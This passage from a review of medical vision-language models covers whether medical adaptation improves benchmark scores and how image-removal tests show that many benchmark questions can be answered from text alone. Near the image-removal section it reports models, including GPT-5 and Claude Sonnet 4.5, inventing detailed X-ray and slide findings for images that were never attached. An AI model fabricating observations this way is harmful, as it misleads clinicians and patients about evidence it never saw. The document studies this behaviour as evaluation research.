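The ties are limited evidence that adaptation did little, because a tie can also mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. Five of the eight image question sets are medical subjects from MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions. Each has only 25 test questions, and together they account for ten of the 16 comparisons. If exactly one of the two models is right on ten of the 25 questions, one model must be right on eight of those ten to count as better, a gap of 24 points. The other three sets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE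 and PathVQA) are larger, and the two models in each pair mostly had similar scores on them, which is better evidence that adaptation did little.

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on each of the three larger datasets. The medical models still showed no overall advantage, winning one comparison, tying four and losing one.

The difference between tasks that resemble the training material and tasks that don't is clearer in the text models. Most of these were adapted using PubMed articles. After fine-tuning, they beat their base models in 54% of comparisons on medical knowledge questions, although by only 1.6 points on average. On questions about real clinical notes, which differ from journal articles in language and form, they beat their base models in 7% of comparisons and tied in 91%.

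### Four tasks of rising difficulty

Both of those image models date from 2023. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) added a newer pair, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and tested it alongside LLaVA and LLaVA-Med. The LLaVA models (LLaVA v1.6 and LLaVA-Med v1.5) are only loosely matched, because they share a language model but may differ in more than medical training.

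The four tasks are yes/no decisions, ordered by how many visual signs a doctor has to weigh. Each task has 50 positive and 50 negative images. McLaughlin and colleagues tested six wordings per task, each with and without an instruction to answer in one word. The table shows averages over the six wordings that included the instruction. The first number is the percentage correct and the second is F1 times 100, with refusals counted as wrong in both.

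| Task | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour on MRI | 60 / 70 | 79 / 83 | 69 / 66 | 58 / 25 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-ray | 45 / 54 | 70 / 59 | 56 / 35 | 50 / 44 |
| Skin cancer | 32 / 42 | 58 / 60 | 50 / 36 | 49 / 38 |
| Breast cancer under the microscope | 41 / 51 | 51 / 38 | 51 / 13 | 51 / 23 |

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that performance falls towards chance as tasks get harder and that adaptation brings no consistent benefit. The first conclusion is well supported, since no model got more than 51% right on the breast cancer task. This result is striking for MedGemma, because its training included a great many microscopy images.

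The second conclusion depends on which pair of models is compared and which measure is used. F1 is a poor guide here because, on a balanced test, a model that answers "yes" for every image gets an F1 of 67 and one that always answers "no" gets 0. On pneumonia, LLaVA-Med's accuracy was 50% on all six wordings of the question, and its F1 was 67 on four of them and 0 on two. It apparently gave every image the same answer within each wording. Its average F1 of 44 is still higher than LLaVA's 35, although LLaVA got more answers right.

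LLaVA-Med never scores a higher percentage correct than LLaVA, while MedGemma outscores Gemma on all four tasks. Part of MedGemma's lead comes from answering more questions. Gemma refused 37% of the skin cancer questions and MedGemma refused none. Among the questions Gemma answered, it was right about 50% of the time on skin cancer and 59% on pneumonia, compared with 58% and 70% for MedGemma. With only 100 images per task, the smaller of these gaps could be noise.

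The measured effect of adaptation also depends heavily on the wording. These are the percentages correct for four of the twelve pneumonia prompts:

| Prompt | Gemma | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" as option A, "No pneumonia" as option B, in one word | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| The same options in reverse order, in one word | 52 | 75 | +23 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? In one word | 15 | 72 | +57 |
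| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The last two rows show results for the same question about the same X-rays, with and without the one-word instruction. With the instruction, Gemma refused 84% of the time. Without it, MedGemma refused every time, while Gemma always answered and was right half the time. A tester who tried only one of these prompts could conclude that medical adaptation greatly helped the model or severely harmed it, depending on the prompt.

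McLaughlin and colleagues then checked whether yes/no questions understated the models' knowledge. Each model wrote a detailed description of the image, and GPT-5.1, which saw only that text, decided whether the disease was present. They report that this raised F1 scores by 10 to 23 points on the tasks of intermediate difficulty. On pneumonia, Gemma reached 65 and MedGemma 64. On skin cancer, Gemma rose by 23 points to 65. Brain tumour scores hardly changed, and breast cancer scores stayed near chance.

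Most of these gains probably don't reflect hidden medical knowledge. Gemma, which had lost many points by refusing to answer, made the 23-point gain and also gained more than MedGemma on pneumonia (11 points against 5). The two-step procedure produced no refusals. When McLaughlin and colleagues scored only the questions Gemma had answered directly, its F1 was already 76 on pneumonia and 71 on skin cancer, higher than after the descriptions. An F1 of 65 on a balanced test is slightly below what a model would get by always answering "yes".

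### The case for adaptation: MedGemma

Sellergren and colleagues provide the best-documented evidence that adaptation works. They first trained the image encoder further on millions of medical image–text pairs, then trained the whole model on a mixture with about 12% medical image data, and finally used reinforcement learning on medical images. Their model was trained on far more clinical imaging than LLaVA-Med or Med-Flamingo. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter version with its base model, using macro F1 for chest X-rays and accuracy for the other tasks.

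| Test | Source of the images | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, checked labels | In training | 81.2 | 88.9 | 7.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, second set | In training | 26.7 | 40.5 | 13.8 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | New | 32.6 | 48.1 | 15.5 |
| ChestX-ray14, chest X-rays | New | 32.0 | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Microscopy questions | In training | 37.1 | 69.8 | 32.7 |
| Skin questions | In training | 52.5 | 71.8 | 19.3 |
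| Eye photographs | In training | 14.4 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| MedXpertQA, exam questions with images | New | 22.3 | 24.4 | 2.1 |

Most of these gains are too large to be explained by noise or a slightly better prompt. Trouble with the answer format may partly explain Gemma's 14.4% on eye photographs, but it is a less plausible explanation for its 52.5% on skin. In the 27-billion-parameter pair, the medical model also outscores its base model, by 23.7 points on CheXpert and 13.9 on ChestX-ray14.

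Sellergren and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean data from new sources, so CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 are new-dataset tests. The five conditions scored on CheXpert are the same five scored on MIMIC-CXR. Gains on the new datasets are at least as large as on MIMIC-CXR, the familiar source, which is good evidence that skill at naming chest conditions carries over to X-rays from other hospitals.

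The image questions in MedXpertQA are closer to a new task, because they also include a patient's history and require expert knowledge. On these questions, the gain shrinks to 2.1 points for the smaller pair of models and 3.2 for the larger. Both smaller models score barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and with 2,000 questions the 2.1-point difference between them may be noise. The abstract gives a more favourable range of 2.6 to 10% for "medical image question answering", but those figures match the gains on the text-only part of MedXpertQA.

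Sellergren and colleagues also tested whether MedGemma is a better starting point than Gemma for further training. They fine-tuned the 4B version of each model on three datasets that were new to MedGemma, for detecting a collapsed lung on X-ray, classifying patches of bowel tissue and classifying skin lesions. MedGemma generally did better, most clearly when they used only 10% of the training images, which matters because a hospital may have only a few hundred labelled images. On the collapsed-lung task, the fine-tuned Gemma always predicted the more common class. However, MedGemma's earlier training had already included all three types of image, and Sellergren and colleagues used the same learning rate for both models, whereas Jeong and colleagues tuned it for each model.

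Sellergren and colleagues tested what they call agentic behaviour with AgentClinic, in which the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient and reaches a diagnosis. They report a gain of 10.8% over the base model on cases from a source that was not in training. MedGemma 27B also scored higher than human physicians on another set of cases. The 4B models had trouble following the instructions and were unsuited to the task. An interactive consultation differs from ordinary question answering much more than one X-ray collection differs from another, so these results are some of the better evidence for transfer across tasks. But the cases contain only text, so the results don't show that skill with images carried over.

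Outsiders also can't check how closely the tests with the largest gains resemble the training data, because the microscopy, skin and eye tests are private, as is much of the training data for those specialties. Sellergren and colleagues did keep the test cases out of MedGemma's training.

### A pair with published training data

In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this uncertainty. They adapted Qwen2-VL at two sizes and published the training data, about 3.57 million samples. Some 72% of the text the models learned to produce was medical, and the rest was general text meant to preserve other skills. They also compared every training image with every test image, using a compact fingerprint that survives resizing and compression, and removed the 6,273 training samples that matched. The general training of Qwen2-VL itself remains undisclosed.

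| Benchmark | Gain at 7 billion parameters | Gain at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CareQA-Vision, closed | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| CareQA-Vision, open | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| PathMMU (pathology) | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| ProbMed (yes/no) | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| SLAKE | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| MMMU (general subjects) | −5.8 | 2.1 |

The medical gains are moderate and very similar at the two model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. CareQA-Vision, the newest test, is built from Spanish residency exams and has only 165 closed questions, so a gain of 4.8 points there means eight more correct answers.

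SLAKE is the exception. Guasch-Martí and colleagues left all SLAKE examples out of training, and the training brought no improvement on it. Lingshu and Hulu-Med, two medical model families that were trained on SLAKE's training questions, score roughly 15 to 20 points above the other models on it. This supports the earlier suggestion that adapted models do well on the older question sets partly because they were trained on questions from those sets.

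The effect of adaptation also varied with the form of the task. On HEART, another closed benchmark, it raised classification accuracy by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. On questions about marked regions, the smaller model gained 4.0 points but the larger one lost 5.9, even though the training data included boxes.

A newer general model can outperform an older one adapted for medicine. Qwen3-VL-8B, with no medical adaptation, scored higher than the adapted 7B model on nine of the ten benchmarks in the comparison, all except PathMMU. Comparing the adapted model with its base shows what adaptation added to Qwen2-VL, but a hospital choosing a model also has to consider the other models available.

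### Fine-tuning a general model instead

A hospital with some labelled images of its own can fine-tune a general model directly. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared this with using specialist models, by which they mean models trained mostly on medical data. They tested 18 models on 12 datasets.

For diagnosis, they used models that match images to text and measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it (guessing gives 50%). For question answering, they used models that write answers and measured accuracy on closed questions. Fine-tuning was light in both cases. They trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder for diagnosis, and only the connector and a small set of added weights for question answering.

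They then estimated the average gap between general and specialist models, allowing for differences between datasets and model families. The table gives this gap in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean the general models did better.

| Comparison | Diagnosis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fine-tuned | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| Only the general model fine-tuned, modality familiar to the specialist | 18 (5 to 31) | 9 (3 to 14) |
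| Both fine-tuned, unfamiliar modality | 5 (−1 to 11) | 6 (0 to 11) |

Without fine-tuning, specialist models were better than general models at answering questions, and their lead in diagnosis could be due to chance. The comparison in the second row is useful to a hospital but is weak evidence about the effect of medical adaptation, because only one of the two models had been trained on the dataset. On CheXpert, for instance, fine-tuning raised the general models' average AUROC from 50.4% to 84.5%.

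The third row is the fair test of transfer because both models received the same fine-tuning. If broad medical training taught skills that carry over to any medical image, the specialist models should have adapted better to unfamiliar modalities. They did slightly worse, though both intervals reach zero. Zhong and colleagues suggest that specialisation may add depth at the expense of breadth. The data are compatible with that or with no difference, but they make a large general advantage for specialist models unlikely.

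Their definition of "unfamiliar" is loose. It covers retinal images from a laser scanner, which are rare in medical training data, but also all of OmniMedVQA, which includes many CT and X-ray images. One diagnostic test, PAPILA, has only 56 test images. Contrary to the general trend, LLaVA-Med did well before any fine-tuning on questions about the laser-scanner images, a modality outside its reported training data.

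Zhong and colleagues also ran the question-answering models inside two systems in which several copies of a model take different roles and discuss a case. General and specialist models both benefited slightly, by about the same amount. This is compatible with MedGemma's agentic result, which came from a larger model working alone on text.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, ran ten open models on seven question sets with a single prompt, which told every model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. They stress that large general models match or beat medical ones on several sets. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did beat the medical model Lingshu-32B on four of the seven, but it is more than twice the size. Their results also allow paired comparisons, because Lingshu comes from Qwen2.5-VL:

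| Question set | Lingshu-7B minus its base model | Lingshu-32B minus its base model |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| MMMU, medical part | 10.1 | −7.3 |
| PathVQA | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| PMC-VQA | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| OmniMedVQA | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| VQA-RAD | 3.2 | −7.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Adaptation raised MMMU scores by 10 points at one model size and lowered them by 7 at the other, which is hard to explain by what the models learned about medicine. The shared prompt is a more likely cause. Lingshu-7B scored 64% on OmniMedVQA in this study but 82% in the tests by Guasch-Martí and colleagues. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, the two studies' scores differed by less than three points. Something about this study's set-up, probably the instruction to reason at length, seems to have lowered Lingshu-7B's score.

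Liu and colleagues also split each score into "understanding" and "reasoning" questions and report that models do worse on reasoning. This split is too unreliable to use, because their tables mostly show models doing better on reasoning, and some overall scores are higher than both of their parts, which is impossible for an average.

### Why the studies disagree

Distance from the training data probably explains the most, because the pattern appears even within single studies. MedGemma gained 15 to 18 points on new X-ray collections but only about 2 on exam questions with images. Text models adapted on journal articles improved on medical knowledge but not on clinical notes. Lingshu's largest gain at 7B was on SLAKE, which was in its training data, while Aloe-Vision, whose training data excluded SLAKE, gained nothing there. On modalities that were rare in their training data, specialist models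 lost their advantage once the models being compared had the same fine-tuning. D'Cunha and colleagues' MMBU results also fit, since the benefit of adaptation varied by domain and by model pair.

The gains from adapting a model can be specific. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested models on images with the lesions digitally removed. Qwen3.5-4B still reported the erased lesion in 42.0% of these images. MedScope-4B, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on similarly altered images, did so in only 9.6%, and it also recognised more of the real lesions (84.9% against 75.8%). Lingshu-7B, which had broad medical training, reported the erased lesion in 32.0% of the images, although it recognised only 52.7% of the real ones.

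However, a task's distance from the training data is hard to separate from its difficulty. MedXpertQA is both far from MedGemma's training data and very hard, and a model that scores near chance has little skill for adaptation to improve. MedGemma scored at chance on the breast cancer task despite extensive training on microscopy, which shows that difficulty matters by itself.

Prompts explain much of the remaining disagreement, especially for individual pairs. Changing the prompt can reverse a result, as the pneumonia questions show, and the resulting scores reflect willingness to answer as well as medical skill. The way a tester reads out the answer can have the same effect. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), MedGemma 1.5 was the best of five models at ranking scans by how badly patient movement had blurred them, with an AUROC of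 0.82. But its decisions collapsed onto single classes, so counting only correct decisions would have missed this ability.

The remaining differences between studies come from their choice of benchmarks and models. Small tests produce ties between adapted and base models, and familiar question sets produce gains that may not carry over to other questions. The two most negative studies of image models both rely on LLaVA-Med, which was trained mainly on journal figures. The more pessimistic reading of McLaughlin and colleagues' results also fits LLaVA-Med much better than MedGemma.

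None of these studies combines disclosed medical training data, separately chosen prompts and a set of tasks ranked in advance by their distance from that data. Aloe-Vision's published data would make such a study possible. For now, the evidence suggests that good medical adaptation brings a real gain on familiar kinds of image and question, even when the images come from new hospitals, but little or no gain on tasks that differ from the training data in more than their source.

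## Removing the image to see what a benchmark measures

Most comparisons so far treat a score on image questions as a measure of skill with images. That works only if a model needs the images to answer. Suppose a benchmark asks about chest X-rays, eye photographs and biopsy slides, and each question includes a few lines of patient history. A model that knows which histories go with which diseases could do well on all three just by reading the text. Its scores would look like evidence that image skills carry over from one modality to another.

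Score gains can mislead in the same way. If medical adaptation teaches a model more about diseases in general, its scores can rise on many image tasks even though it reads images no better than before. An evaluator can check for this with an image-removal test, which repeats the questions without the images.

### How to run the test

The evaluator runs the benchmark twice with the same questions, options and scoring, but withholds the images the second time. If accuracy without images is close to chance, the answers are hard to guess from the text. If it is close to accuracy with images, the benchmark score is weak evidence that the model can read images.

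An evaluator can withhold an image by leaving it out silently, replacing it with a blank one, or telling the model that it is missing and asking for a guess. When the image is silently missing, many models answer as if they had seen it. Researchers at Stanford University called this behaviour a mirage in March 2026. They asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, and it wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and a normal heart. When they asked about a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, both with convincing detail. Nearly all the models gave such answers more often when told to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests.

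A detailed description of an image is therefore poor evidence that a model used it, and reading a model's explanations can't replace the test.

### How much accuracy frontier models keep

The Stanford researchers tested four frontier models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks. Three were medical: VQA-RAD, the image questions in MedXpertQA, and MicroVQA, which is about microscopy. The others were MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU exam questions, and two sets of questions about videos. When the researchers removed the images without saying so in the prompt, the models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, and the researchers place the medical ones at the upper end.

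GPT-5.1 answered 877 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions correctly without the images, and 65.5% with them. The ratio is

$$\frac{877/2000}{0.655} = \frac{0.4385}{0.655} \approx 0.67$$

But these questions have five options, so guessing would earn 20% in either run. Without that 20%, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.4385 - 0.20}{0.655 - 0.20} = \frac{0.2385}{0.455} \approx 0.52$$

GPT-5.1 therefore kept about half of its accuracy above chance, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to test image reading. The same calculation for three of the models gives:

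| MedXpertQA, image questions | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them, so being better at answering from text can't explain its lead. It may have declined to answer more often when the image was missing, which would have lowered its score.

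Yes/no questions inflate the raw ratio much more. Suppose a model gets 75% of yes/no questions right with the image and guesses at random without it. Its raw ratio is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67, the same as GPT-5.1's on MedXpertQA, but its ratio above chance is 0 because the text alone didn't help it answer.

This affects the claim that medical benchmarks are the most exposed. On the two medical sets other than VQA-RAD, the published counts for the three models in the table give average raw ratios of about 0.63, almost the same as the 0.64 on MMMU-Pro. The high medical figures therefore seem to come largely from VQA-RAD, probably in part because all 430 of its questions in the Stanford test were yes/no.

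The researchers also stress that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. This is nearly guaranteed for yes/no questions, since guessing earns 50 points and the images can add at most another 50. The comparison is informative for MedXpertQA, but once the 20 points for guessing are removed, text contributes only slightly more than images for GPT-5.1 (23.9 points against 21.7) and less than half as much for Gemini 3 Pro (17.9 against 39.9).

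### Why asking for a guess gives a lower score

Benchmark builders have long used a similar test to remove questions that can be answered without the image, but they often tell the model that the image is missing. *CaptionQA* (2025), for example, describes a filter that tells a language model it can't see the image.

The Stanford researchers compared this approach with removing the image without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro without images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image had been removed and a request for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher without the note in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two. The usual filter therefore probably lets through questions that a model can answer without the image in an ordinary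 test.

They suggest that a model answering as if there were an image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, while one told that it is guessing relies on more obvious clues. That is possible, but the comparison covers only one model, and the note also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. More cautious answers or refusals could explain some of the gap. An evaluator can run both versions and use the higher score as the estimate of how well the model can answer from the text alone, without settling why the scores differ.

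Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no medical information, so the model had probably learned something about these question sets in training.

### The same test in Italian

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues found a similar result a few months earlier with Italian medical exam questions (*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, 2025). They hand-picked 60 five-option questions that explicitly required interpreting an image. They then ran every model ten times with the original images and ten times with the same blank placeholder in place of each image.

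| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Three of the four models lost less than 10 points when given a blank image instead of the real one. The correct answer to one question was that the round shadows on a chest X-ray were ECG electrodes. GPT-5-mini still chose this answer with the blank image, and described how regularly the shadows were spaced.

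Felizzi and colleagues interpret the large drop in GPT-4o's score as the strongest sign of visual grounding, but they also report that the score fell mostly because the model refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on a real one.

With only 60 questions, the 95% intervals extend about 7 to 11 points either way, and Gemini's drop amounts to one or two questions. The study also didn't check whether the models had seen the exam in training, but it supports the main Stanford finding on a different exam in another language. It also shows that experts are unreliable judges of whether a question needs its image, since people had chosen all 60 questions as ones that did.

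### A text-only model on chest X-ray questions

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports without seeing the X-rays. The questions fall into five types, which the researchers treat as separate skills: the absence of a finding (36.5%), its presence (36.1%), the diagnoses that could explain it (20.9%), its location (6.1%), and measurements and shapes (0.4%).

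MedGemma scored 83.2% on the set. On a sample of 200 cases it scored 83.8%, while the best of three radiology residents scored 77.3%. Pal and colleagues present this as a milestone at which AI outperformed experts at reading chest X-rays.

The Stanford researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions with the images removed. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to include the questions. On held-out test questions, the fine-tuned model outscored all the frontier vision-language models and beat the human readers by more than 10% on average. This considerably weakens the claimed milestone, because a model can outscore the residents without seeing the X-rays.

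The comparison was uneven because the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this kind and the residents had not. Its score shows how well a model can answer from the wording alone once it has learned the patterns, but other models may not have used those patterns. The patterns plausibly arose because GPT-4o took the correct option from a real report and made up the rest.

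For studies of transfer, the danger is greatest when a developer trains on such a set. A model trained on questions about presence could learn how GPT-4o phrases correct answers, and so improve on questions about absence, diagnosis and location. The developer would see gains on several untrained tasks, even though none of the gains came from reading the X-ray.

### Which benchmarks need their images

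*NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) compares several medical benchmarks by how far above chance a score can get without the images. For each benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the questions without the images, and a simple rule gives each question the most common answer for its template. The margin is the number of points by which the higher of the two accuracies exceeds chance.

| Benchmark (closed questions) | Chance | Best score without images | Margin |
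|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, health and medicine | 26.0% | 55.1% | 29.1 |
| MedXpertQA, image questions | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7 |
| 3D-RAD, chest CT | 45.1% | 68.6% | 23.5 |
| PathVQA, yes/no | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 |
| NeuroQA, brain MRI | 39.5% | 44.6% | 5.1 |

Models without images beat chance by some of the largest margins on questions in the style of medical exams. These questions often describe the patient, and inferring a diagnosis from that description is a medical skill that doesn't involve reading images. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers six such sets, including MedXpertQA and the image challenges of the journals NEJM and JAMA. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with images and 54.0% without, with chance at about 22%. The team also trained a text-only model with 9 billion parameters on such questions, and it scored 34% on MedXpertQA.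 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7 to 49.2% there without images or special training, which suggests that medical knowledge, and perhaps earlier exposure to the questions, contributed more than simple patterns in the wording. As language models improve, they can also need a benchmark's images less.

Questions made from image labels can be much harder to answer without the image. On the multiple-choice questions in *RadImageNet-VQA*, a set of CT and MRI images, accuracy without images fell to the 25% expected from guessing. When D'Cunha and colleagues removed the images from MMBU, accuracy on its closed questions was also close to chance on average. So medical questions don't have to contain strong textual cues.

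Removing the cues doesn't guarantee a good test, though. Abbasi and colleagues deleted question templates that nearly always had the same answer, balanced "yes" and "no" answers, and spread the correct options evenly across the letters. This cut accuracy without images from over 80% to 44.6%. On the test questions, always choosing the most common answer still scored 49.4%, while the best vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5%. Two resident doctors averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Many of the reference answers come from software measurements or clinical tests that a person can't reproduce by looking at the scan, so a low score here is weak evidence of poor image reading.

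### Checking each task separately

A benchmark's overall result can hide large differences between tasks. *SurgCheck* (2026) reports an image-removal test on questions about surgery, using an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned for such questions. Without the images, the model's score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 on questions about what action is taking place, and from 52.6 to 47.8 on questions about the target of the action. Questions about spatial relations depended much more on the image. Judged by its normal score alone, the model would have seemed impressive at recognising actions, although it could get most of that score from the question alone.

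In a transfer study, the evaluator should therefore run the test on every task and on every model being compared. Here is a made-up result for one withheld task:

| | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 50% |
| After training on other tasks | 70% | 59% |
| Gain | 10 points | 9 points |

Most of the 10-point gain could have come from better use of the text, because the model gained almost as much when it had no images. Transfer of an image skill would be a much more plausible explanation if accuracy without images had stayed at 50%. None of the withheld-task experiments with Med-MAT, CrossMed or Med-R1 separates these two explanations by testing the model without images.

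### Dropping the questions that models answer without images

The Stanford researchers propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. The evaluator runs every model in the comparison without images and drops each question that any of them answered correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model and drops the questions it gets right too. The researchers applied the basic version to three models and three benchmarks. The arrows show accuracy on the full set and on the questions that remained.

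| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Scores fell in eight of the nine cases, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro. The researchers think these changes in rank suggest that answers from text had inflated the original rankings. They also warn that the new scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

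The method has a serious flaw, because a model can also answer a question correctly by luck. If three models guess independently on five-option questions that contain no textual cues, the probability that at least one gets a given question right is

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

B-Clean would therefore drop about 49% of a benchmark even if the text held no clues to the answers. It dropped 74% of MedXpertQA and 77% of MicroVQA, so the text clearly helped, but these percentages greatly overstate the share of questions that a model can answer from text. The problem grows with the number of models. *DatBench* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of $M$ models guesses an $N$-option question correctly as $1 - (1 - 1/N)^M$, so 27 models guessing at random would eliminate practically every four-option question.

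The counts for MicroVQA also suggest that luck played a large part. If the three models' successes without images had been independent, the method would have dropped 79% of the questions, close to the actual 77%. If most of the successes had come from obvious cues that all three models could use, their successes would have overlapped much more, and the method would have dropped fewer questions.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared random guessing with a rule that flags a question if at least one of five models answers it correctly without the image. The questions came from ten domains, including chest X-rays and pathology. The rule flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions and 86.2% of yes/no questions. With five random guessers instead of the models, it would have flagged 69.9% and 96.9%. A high percentage is therefore not, by itself,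 evidence of textual cues.

The questions that remain are also not a fair sample. Suppose the text of a benchmark is neutral in 100 questions, points to the right answer in 100, and points to a wrong answer in 100. Without the image, each of three models gets 20% of the neutral questions right, 60% of the helpful ones and 5% of the misleading ones. Removing every question that any model got right would leave about 51 neutral, 6 helpful and 86 misleading questions. Misleading questions would then make up 60% of the benchmark, up from a third, and models would do worse on it even if they read the images well.

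This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues' filtered set shows below-chance accuracy more clearly. They selected and repaired 1,000 questions, partly by how much each depended on its image. Without images, accuracy fell to 5.2%, when guessing would get at least 20%. With images, the models scored 26.6%, and they did slightly better (28.5%) when given only the image and the options. Filtering can also concentrate faulty questions, because models rarely choose the reference answer when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues attributed 29 of the 70 errors they classified on their set to problems with the question or the data.

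The changes in ranking are weak evidence too. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA, which could easily be chance. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance. But without images, GPT-5.1 had answered slightly fewer of those questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro (47.9% against 49.6%), so being better at answering from text alone doesn't explain its lead.

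Better filters account for lucky guesses. *DatBench* drops an open question if even one of 27 models answers it correctly without the image, because a lucky guess is unlikely, but drops a multiple-choice question only if more models answer it correctly. *CaptionQA* tests one model on each question ten times, shuffling the options each time, and drops the question only if accuracy is above a threshold slightly higher than chance. This still removes some sound questions. If four correct answers out of ten were enough to drop a four-option question, a model guessing at random would eliminate 22% of them. For most purposes, it is simpler to keep all the questions and report accuracy with and without images next to the chance level.

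### What the test can't show

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and the X-ray shows pneumonia. A model that answers "pneumonia" both with and without the X-ray may have relied on the history both times, or it may have used the X-ray when it was there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also notes that the output alone doesn't reveal whether a model ignored an image it was given. It therefore compares the model's answers with and without the image, and treats the result only as an indirect sign of whether the model used it.

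Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the question text often supplies the same information as the image. Adding the image raised average accuracy by 8.7 points when the models already had the full question, and by 14.1 points, from 29.7% to 43.8%, when they had only the answer options. The models could evidently get more from the images than the ordinary test shows, because that test removes the image but keeps the full question.

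A large drop is ambiguous as well, because it may come from refusals, as with GPT-4o. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or did not match the question. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the models answered 45 to 88% of such inputs as if the image were valid before training, and 3 to 18% afterward. On MMStar, a general benchmark not used in the training, this share fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the real images stayed within one point. An evaluator who counted refusals as errors would get a much lower ratio after this training, although the model was no better at answering questions about real images.

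Evaluators need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because if a model refuses most of the questions, its accuracy without images doesn't measure how well they can be answered from their text alone. The evaluator can then require the model to choose an option, or test the questions with a text-only model instead.

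## Altering the options, the wording and the image

An evaluator can shuffle the answer options, reword the question, blur an X-ray or replace it with one that shows a different disease, and then see how the model's answers change. These smaller alterations can show which part of the image or question a model relies on, unlike removing the image, which takes away everything in it at once.

### What should change and what should not

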